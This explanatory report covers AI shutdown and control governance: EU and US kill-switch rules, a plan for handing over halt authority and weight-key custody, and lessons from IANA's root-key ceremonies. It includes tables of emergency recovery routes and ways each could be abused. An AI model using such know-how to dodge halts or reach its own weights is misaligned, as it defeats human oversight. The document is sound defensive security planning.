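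The European Commission's *Article 14*, a binding European Union rule that doesn't apply yet, will require that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure. It covers high-risk uses, such as hiring, but not every general-purpose model. It doesn't set a threshold for stopping or conditions for restarting. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

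An amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed these duties:

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

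The United States has no federal law of this kind. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill two congressmen introduced on 23 July, would require certain developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting two other officials. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earn at least $500 million a year. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

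Perez surveyed 40 governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. Perez also had two language models classify reports of AI harm, and in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the technical means were mostly missing for agents, while the authority to stop was mostly missing for informational and economic harms. The classification is probably rough, but it suggests that a stop button alone would not be enough in many cases.

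### Moving the stop without a gap

An overlap between old and new holders is much safer for the halt than for a signing key, because an extra holder can stop the model but can't change it. The developer should therefore give the new managers their power early and take the old group's away late:

1. **By 26 February**, the five managers receive logins that can halt the model. The operations group keeps its own.
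2. **On 27 February**, each manager halts a group of spare servers at each site, alone. Two managers then try to restart them and must fail, as must the overnight restart agent. A third manager joins, and the restart must work.
3. **At noon on 1 March**, the operations group loses its other powers, including the power to restart. Its duty manager keeps one login that can only halt, and stays at her desk.
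4. **That afternoon**, the incoming duty manager halts a small part of the live service at each site, with the consent of the customers concerned. Staff measure how long it takes until the last agent stops acting.
5. **If the test succeeds**, the incoming manager states for the record that she now has the duty. Staff cancel the old login and confirm that it no longer works. If the test fails, the outgoing manager stays until a repeat succeeds.

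If each holder has a 1% chance per year of wrongly stopping the system, letting the outgoing holder keep her authority for two extra hours adds a risk of about 1 in 440,000. If she gives it up immediately and the new logins don't work, nobody will be able to halt the live model.

The test should resemble a real emergency. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends measuring takeovers under realistic workloads and communication conditions, and warns that an emergency button is of little help to someone who lacks the information, training, access or time to use it. So at least one manager should get a call at home, at night, without knowing the hour in advance.

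A test on part of the service can miss faults that appear only when thousands of servers receive the order at once. The control unit should also schedule one complete halt at a quiet hour in the following week, after warning every customer. This would let the hospital try its fallback with extra staff on hand.

If the developer no longer trusts the operations group, it should cancel all of the group's access, including its halt logins, because a hostile manager could use even a halt-only login for extortion. This is safe only if other people already have working halt logins, so the new managers should receive and test theirs well before anyone expects a dispute.

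## Recovering when people, equipment or sites are unavailable

The hypothetical developer's plans for 1 March depend on enough custodians turning up, the equipment working and both data centres running. If any of these fails, the developer needs another way to act, which somebody could misuse to get around the custodians. Since 2020, IANA has had serious trouble with a safe, its custodians' travel and a supplier, and it has published most of what it did each time.

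### The safe that would not open

IANA planned to hold its 40th signing ceremony in El Segundo, California, on 12 February 2020. The locks on its two safes had reached the end of their supported life, so IANA arranged to replace both in the days before the ceremony. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the Crypto Officers, reports that the first replacement went well. The old lock on the second safe then failed, with signing equipment inside.

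In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020), the head of IANA announced the first postponement of a ceremony in ten years. IANA had a complete duplicate site in Virginia, but each officer has a deposit box at only one site, so moving the ceremony would have meant flying in three other officers. IANA kept the Virginia site in reserve and hired a locksmith, who drilled for 20 hours over two days, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*. Staff guarded the room in shifts. Three officers stayed on, and the ceremony began on the evening of 15 February, 46 days before anyone needed the signatures.

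IANA gave up the lock as a safeguard and relied on the guards until a new lock was installed. Davies and his staff proposed the repair and planned it with the officers, but the announcements name no formal approver. Under IANA's 2022 procedure, an administrator must run any forced opening while an internal witness watches, and they must check the safe's contents before anyone repairs the lock.

Having spare time helped IANA more than having a spare site. It would have had even more time if it had changed the locks just after a ceremony instead of just before one.

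### A ceremony without its custodians

The next ceremony was due in Virginia on 23 April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most travel. Without new signatures, resolvers that check them would have started to reject every answer in July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) sets out four options, from best to worst:

1. Hold the ceremony as planned.
2. Use only officers who live in the United States. Virginia had three, which is the minimum, so one illness would have prevented the ceremony.
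3. Use only staff from the Los Angeles area, at the California site.
4. Stop signing the root zone and ask operators everywhere to switch off their checks.

The president of PTI, the affiliate that operates the key, could move to the second option, but the third required a decision by ICANN's president and the fourth a decision by its Board. This design is sensible because the person with the most to gain from a shortcut can't choose the most drastic one. An internal committee changed the rules on 6 April to allow these options, the Board approved the plan on 16 April, and ICANN used the third option a week later.

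In the ceremony described in ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, four officers wrapped their deposit-box keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent them to California. Different employees looked after the keys. Staff opened the bags only during the ceremony, on camera, so that each officer could check that their key looked as they had left it. Seven people were in the building. The officers watched by video and could interrupt, and the auditor also watched remotely.

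Staff produced signatures covering nine months instead of three, which IANA's current policy allows only if executives at both the key's operator and Verisign approve. IANA held back the later signatures and released the last set to Verisign on 16 November, according to Pavez (2020), IANA's cryptographic key manager. If someone had stolen one of Verisign's future keys in the meantime, IANA could have discarded the signature for that key.

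The plan relaxed the requirement for independent people to be present. On a mailing list for network operators, Sergey Myasoedov had objected that the officers were the only source of confidence in the root key, so using it without them would damage trust. Davies replied, in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020), that trust also rested on public footage, published logs and outside audits. He was right that secret misuse would have been difficult, but footage and audits mostly reveal misuse afterwards. Officers who attend by video have already handed over their keys to the box, so they can't refuse to open it as they could in the room.

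The emergency format also lasted longer than planned. In December 2020 the Board extended it through 2021, and in-person ceremonies resumed only in 2022 (Arends, 2026, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*). The extension was reasonable, and it required a new vote. A developer should likewise give every emergency rule an end date, so that keeping it requires a decision.

### The key that IANA made and never used

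In April 2023, IANA learned that the maker of its hardware security modules was leaving the business. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023), the modules could not export the root key to another maker's device. IANA was about to create the next root key on the same equipment, and it went ahead because it would have had fewer options without a new key.

By July 2023, IANA expected to abandon that key. Its *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans* reports that it had bought spare modules, would keep the key as a fallback, and would not yet publish it for resolvers to trust. IANA could therefore abandon the key without disrupting resolvers, since none would depend on it. In March 2024, IANA revised its key policy to cover a replacement module, the Thales Luna. It created another key on that device the same year and scheduled the switch to that key for October 2026.

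The change lowered the required certification from level 4 of an older US standard to level 3 of its successor. According to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), the main feature lost was tamper monitoring that erases the key even when the module is switched off. IANA did not replace this feature, arguing that extra controls would be redundant because it would respond to a break-in the same way at either level. IANA's policy committee, whose members come from PTI and ICANN, has to approve such changes to the policy.

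I find that argument weak, because IANA responds only once it notices the break-in, and automatic erasure protects the key before then. IANA's stronger point is that the monitoring needs constant power, so a dead battery could disable the module. A thief would also still have to get past the existing safes and officers to reach the device.

With the new modules, the same activation cards also work at both sites, and only the deposit boxes tie an officer to one site. This could help if a site fails, but three cards stolen in Virginia would also work in California.

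The invented developer should find out before 1 March whether another maker's module can read its custodians' cards. If it can't, the developer should buy a spare module now and plan to re-encrypt its backups under a new key while the old equipment still works.

### When custodians lose their shares

After Dan Kaminsky died in April 2021, IANA had to find the card holding his recovery share. Davies recounted the search at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). IANA had no emergency contact for him and found his relatives through press interviews. They didn't know where he kept the card, because he was supposed to keep that secret. Probate took months. His family eventually flew to New York, where the bank drilled open his deposit box, and the card was still in its sealed bag from 2010.

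Steve Crocker, who was in the audience, suggested that custodians write down where their shares are and divide that note among several people. This would take little effort, and the developer should do it. The note would reveal only the shares' location, but that would also help a thief.

Davies, the head of IANA, also said that four of the seven shares were enough for recovery, but IANA's written policy requires five. People in an emergency could easily make the same mistake.

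The policy asks for separate recovery procedures when two to four shares are permanently lost and when more than four are. It doesn't explain the dividing line, but the arithmetic suggests a reason:

| Shares lost | Shares left | Can the remaining holders rebuild the key? | Could someone with all the lost shares rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 5 | Yes, with nobody to spare | No |
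| 3 or 4 | 4 or 3 | No | No |
| 5 or more | 2 or fewer | No | Yes |

If two to four shares are lost, recovery is at risk or already impossible, but the key is still secret, so only new shares are needed. If five are lost, a thief may have everything needed to decrypt a stolen backup, so a new key is needed and the old backups must be destroyed. The policy leaves the steps to other documents. Issuing new shares takes all seven holders, so IANA would first have to recruit replacements.

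IANA can lose three shares without losing the root key, because working modules still hold it. The hypothetical developer erased its wrapping key from the module at the February ceremony, so if it loses three shares, nobody can open the backups that key protects. The developer will then have to make new backups from the weights in the running service while it still has access to them.

### Four ways back in, and how to abuse them

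Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff first look for another date if officers can't attend. If there is no time to reschedule, they film the session and drill open the deposit boxes, unless the officers can send their keys ahead. If neither site is accessible, staff create a temporary root key on a module at another location.

The last measure bypasses the officers, the safes and both sites. The public is still protected because a resolver will not trust the temporary key until its software or its administrator accepts it. IANA has to give operators at least 30 days' notice before it relies on a new key in an emergency, and it has time to wait because Verisign should already hold at least 33 days of signatures. An AI developer's servers have no such independent administrators, so the developer has to build in the delay itself.

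Every emergency route is a second way to gain control, and an attacker will compare it with the normal one. The speeds in this table are rough estimates for the invented developer:

| Route | Speed | How somebody could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed credentials in a safe | Minutes to hours | Anyone who reaches the safe can use them, and the broken seal only shows it later |
| Higher recovery threshold | Days, or months if a share is missing | Colluding custodians claim an emergency; a few absent ones can block a real recovery |
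| Waiting period with public notice | As long as the wait, perhaps 3 to 30 days | An attacker gives notice when nobody is reading, or floods people with false alarms |
| Duplicate site | Hours, if its staff and credentials are ready | A second building to break into and a second group to bribe |

Keeping a sealed spare share of the wrapping key lowers the number of custodians needed to decrypt the weights. If the developer puts an eighth share in a safe, any four custodians can decrypt them together with whoever can open the safe, even though the policy requires five.

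The event that makes recovery necessary can also leave too few custodians available to meet a high recovery threshold. If a disaster cuts each custodian's availability from 90% to 60%, the chance of reaching at least five of seven custodians falls from 97.4% to 42%. Even then, the chance of reaching at least three is 90%.

Davies pointed out at the workshop that IANA keeps its encrypted backups in the same buildings as the modules they back up, so a disaster that destroyed all the modules would probably destroy the backups too. A third site would help, but he noted that it would also give attackers another target.

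For the wrapping key, the developer should require five of the seven custodians, a message to all seven, and a three-day wait. Backups can nearly always wait that long, and the delay gives an honest custodian time to object. A duplicate site is better for urgent fixes. The halt needs no emergency route, because any of five duty managers can already trigger it alone.

### Three custodians missing and one site down

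At 9:00 on 1 March, three of the seven custodians are on the same delayed flight and nobody can reach them. The rented data centre has lost its network connection. The developer still has four custodians, all five duty managers and the data centre it owns.

Servers that are offline may still be running agents on customers' files stored in the same building, and a halt order can't reach them. The first call should therefore go to the cloud provider's staff, who can look at the machines and cut their power.

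| Matter | What it needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Halting the model | One duty manager | Proceeds; the provider's staff cut power at the rented site |
| Serving customers | One working site | Proceeds at reduced capacity, with critical customers first |
| Urgent safety fix | The operations group's signature, until the switch | Proceeds after two custodians have checked the release on their own devices |
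| Switching to the new signing key and privileges | Every server at both sites | Waits until noon on 2 March |
| Opening an encrypted backup | Five custodians | Waits, because only four are reachable |
| Restarting the rented site | The current list of accepted keys and three duty managers | Waits until staff have inspected the machines |

Postponing is right because the operations group is cooperating and the developer does not have to switch that day. The group should not extend its own authority, so at least three custodians sign the postponement. It ends automatically after a day unless they renew it. If the site is still offline on 3 March, the control unit should take over at the working site and keep the offline site disconnected until staff have installed the new key list there.

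If the developer suspected the operations group, it should switch the working site at once and leave the rented machines off, because running at half capacity is better than giving a hostile group another day of control.

The witness records:

- when and how staff tried to reach each absent custodian;
- when the rented site went silent, and who confirmed that its machines were off;
- who signed the postponement and when it expires;
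- every release, login and restart by the operations group during the extra day;
- any emergency route that somebody proposed, and why the others accepted or rejected it.

The developer's public log needs only one entry that day, giving the new date and a brief reason. The last item on the list is for the auditor, who should check whether people used the sealed envelope before trying the telephone.

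### A schedule of drills

People can find serious gaps even in a drill on paper. The Dutch registry SIDN, which runs the .nl domain, asked what would happen if it lost all its keys. Stefan Ubbink told the same workshop that SIDN then found it had no backups of some of the keys that sign its records. Its software replaced those keys every 90 days, and staff made the backups by hand. SIDN now creates a year's keys in advance and backs them up together, with an alert in case somebody forgets.

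Rarely used equipment needs real tests. Davies said in 2021 that IANA had not seen the recovery holders' cards since 2010 and relied on a yearly statement from each holder. He suggested testing the cards every five to ten years. That interval is too long for the developer, which has no working module to fall back on if three cards fail.

| How often | Drill | What it must demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
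| Every month | Call all custodians without warning | At least five answer within a day and correctly state the thresholds |
| Every three months | Disconnect one data centre | Staff can confirm that its agents have stopped, and returning servers reject old keys |
| Every six months | Five custodians open a backup at the other site, using a different five each time | The decrypted file matches the evaluators' hash, and every card works within a year |
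| Every year | Ask on paper what happens if each key is lost | Every key has a current backup or a written plan to replace it |
| Every year | Use each emergency route on a test system | The alarm reaches all seven custodians, an objection stops the process, and the used credential no longer works |
| Every two years | Recreate the system on another maker's modules | The developer can leave its supplier without losing access |

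Drills can also help an attacker, because people who expect strange requests may approve a malicious one. Custodians should use test keys in drills wherever possible, and an outside trustee should hold a sealed list of the planned drills. A custodian who doubts a request can ask the trustee whether it is on the list.
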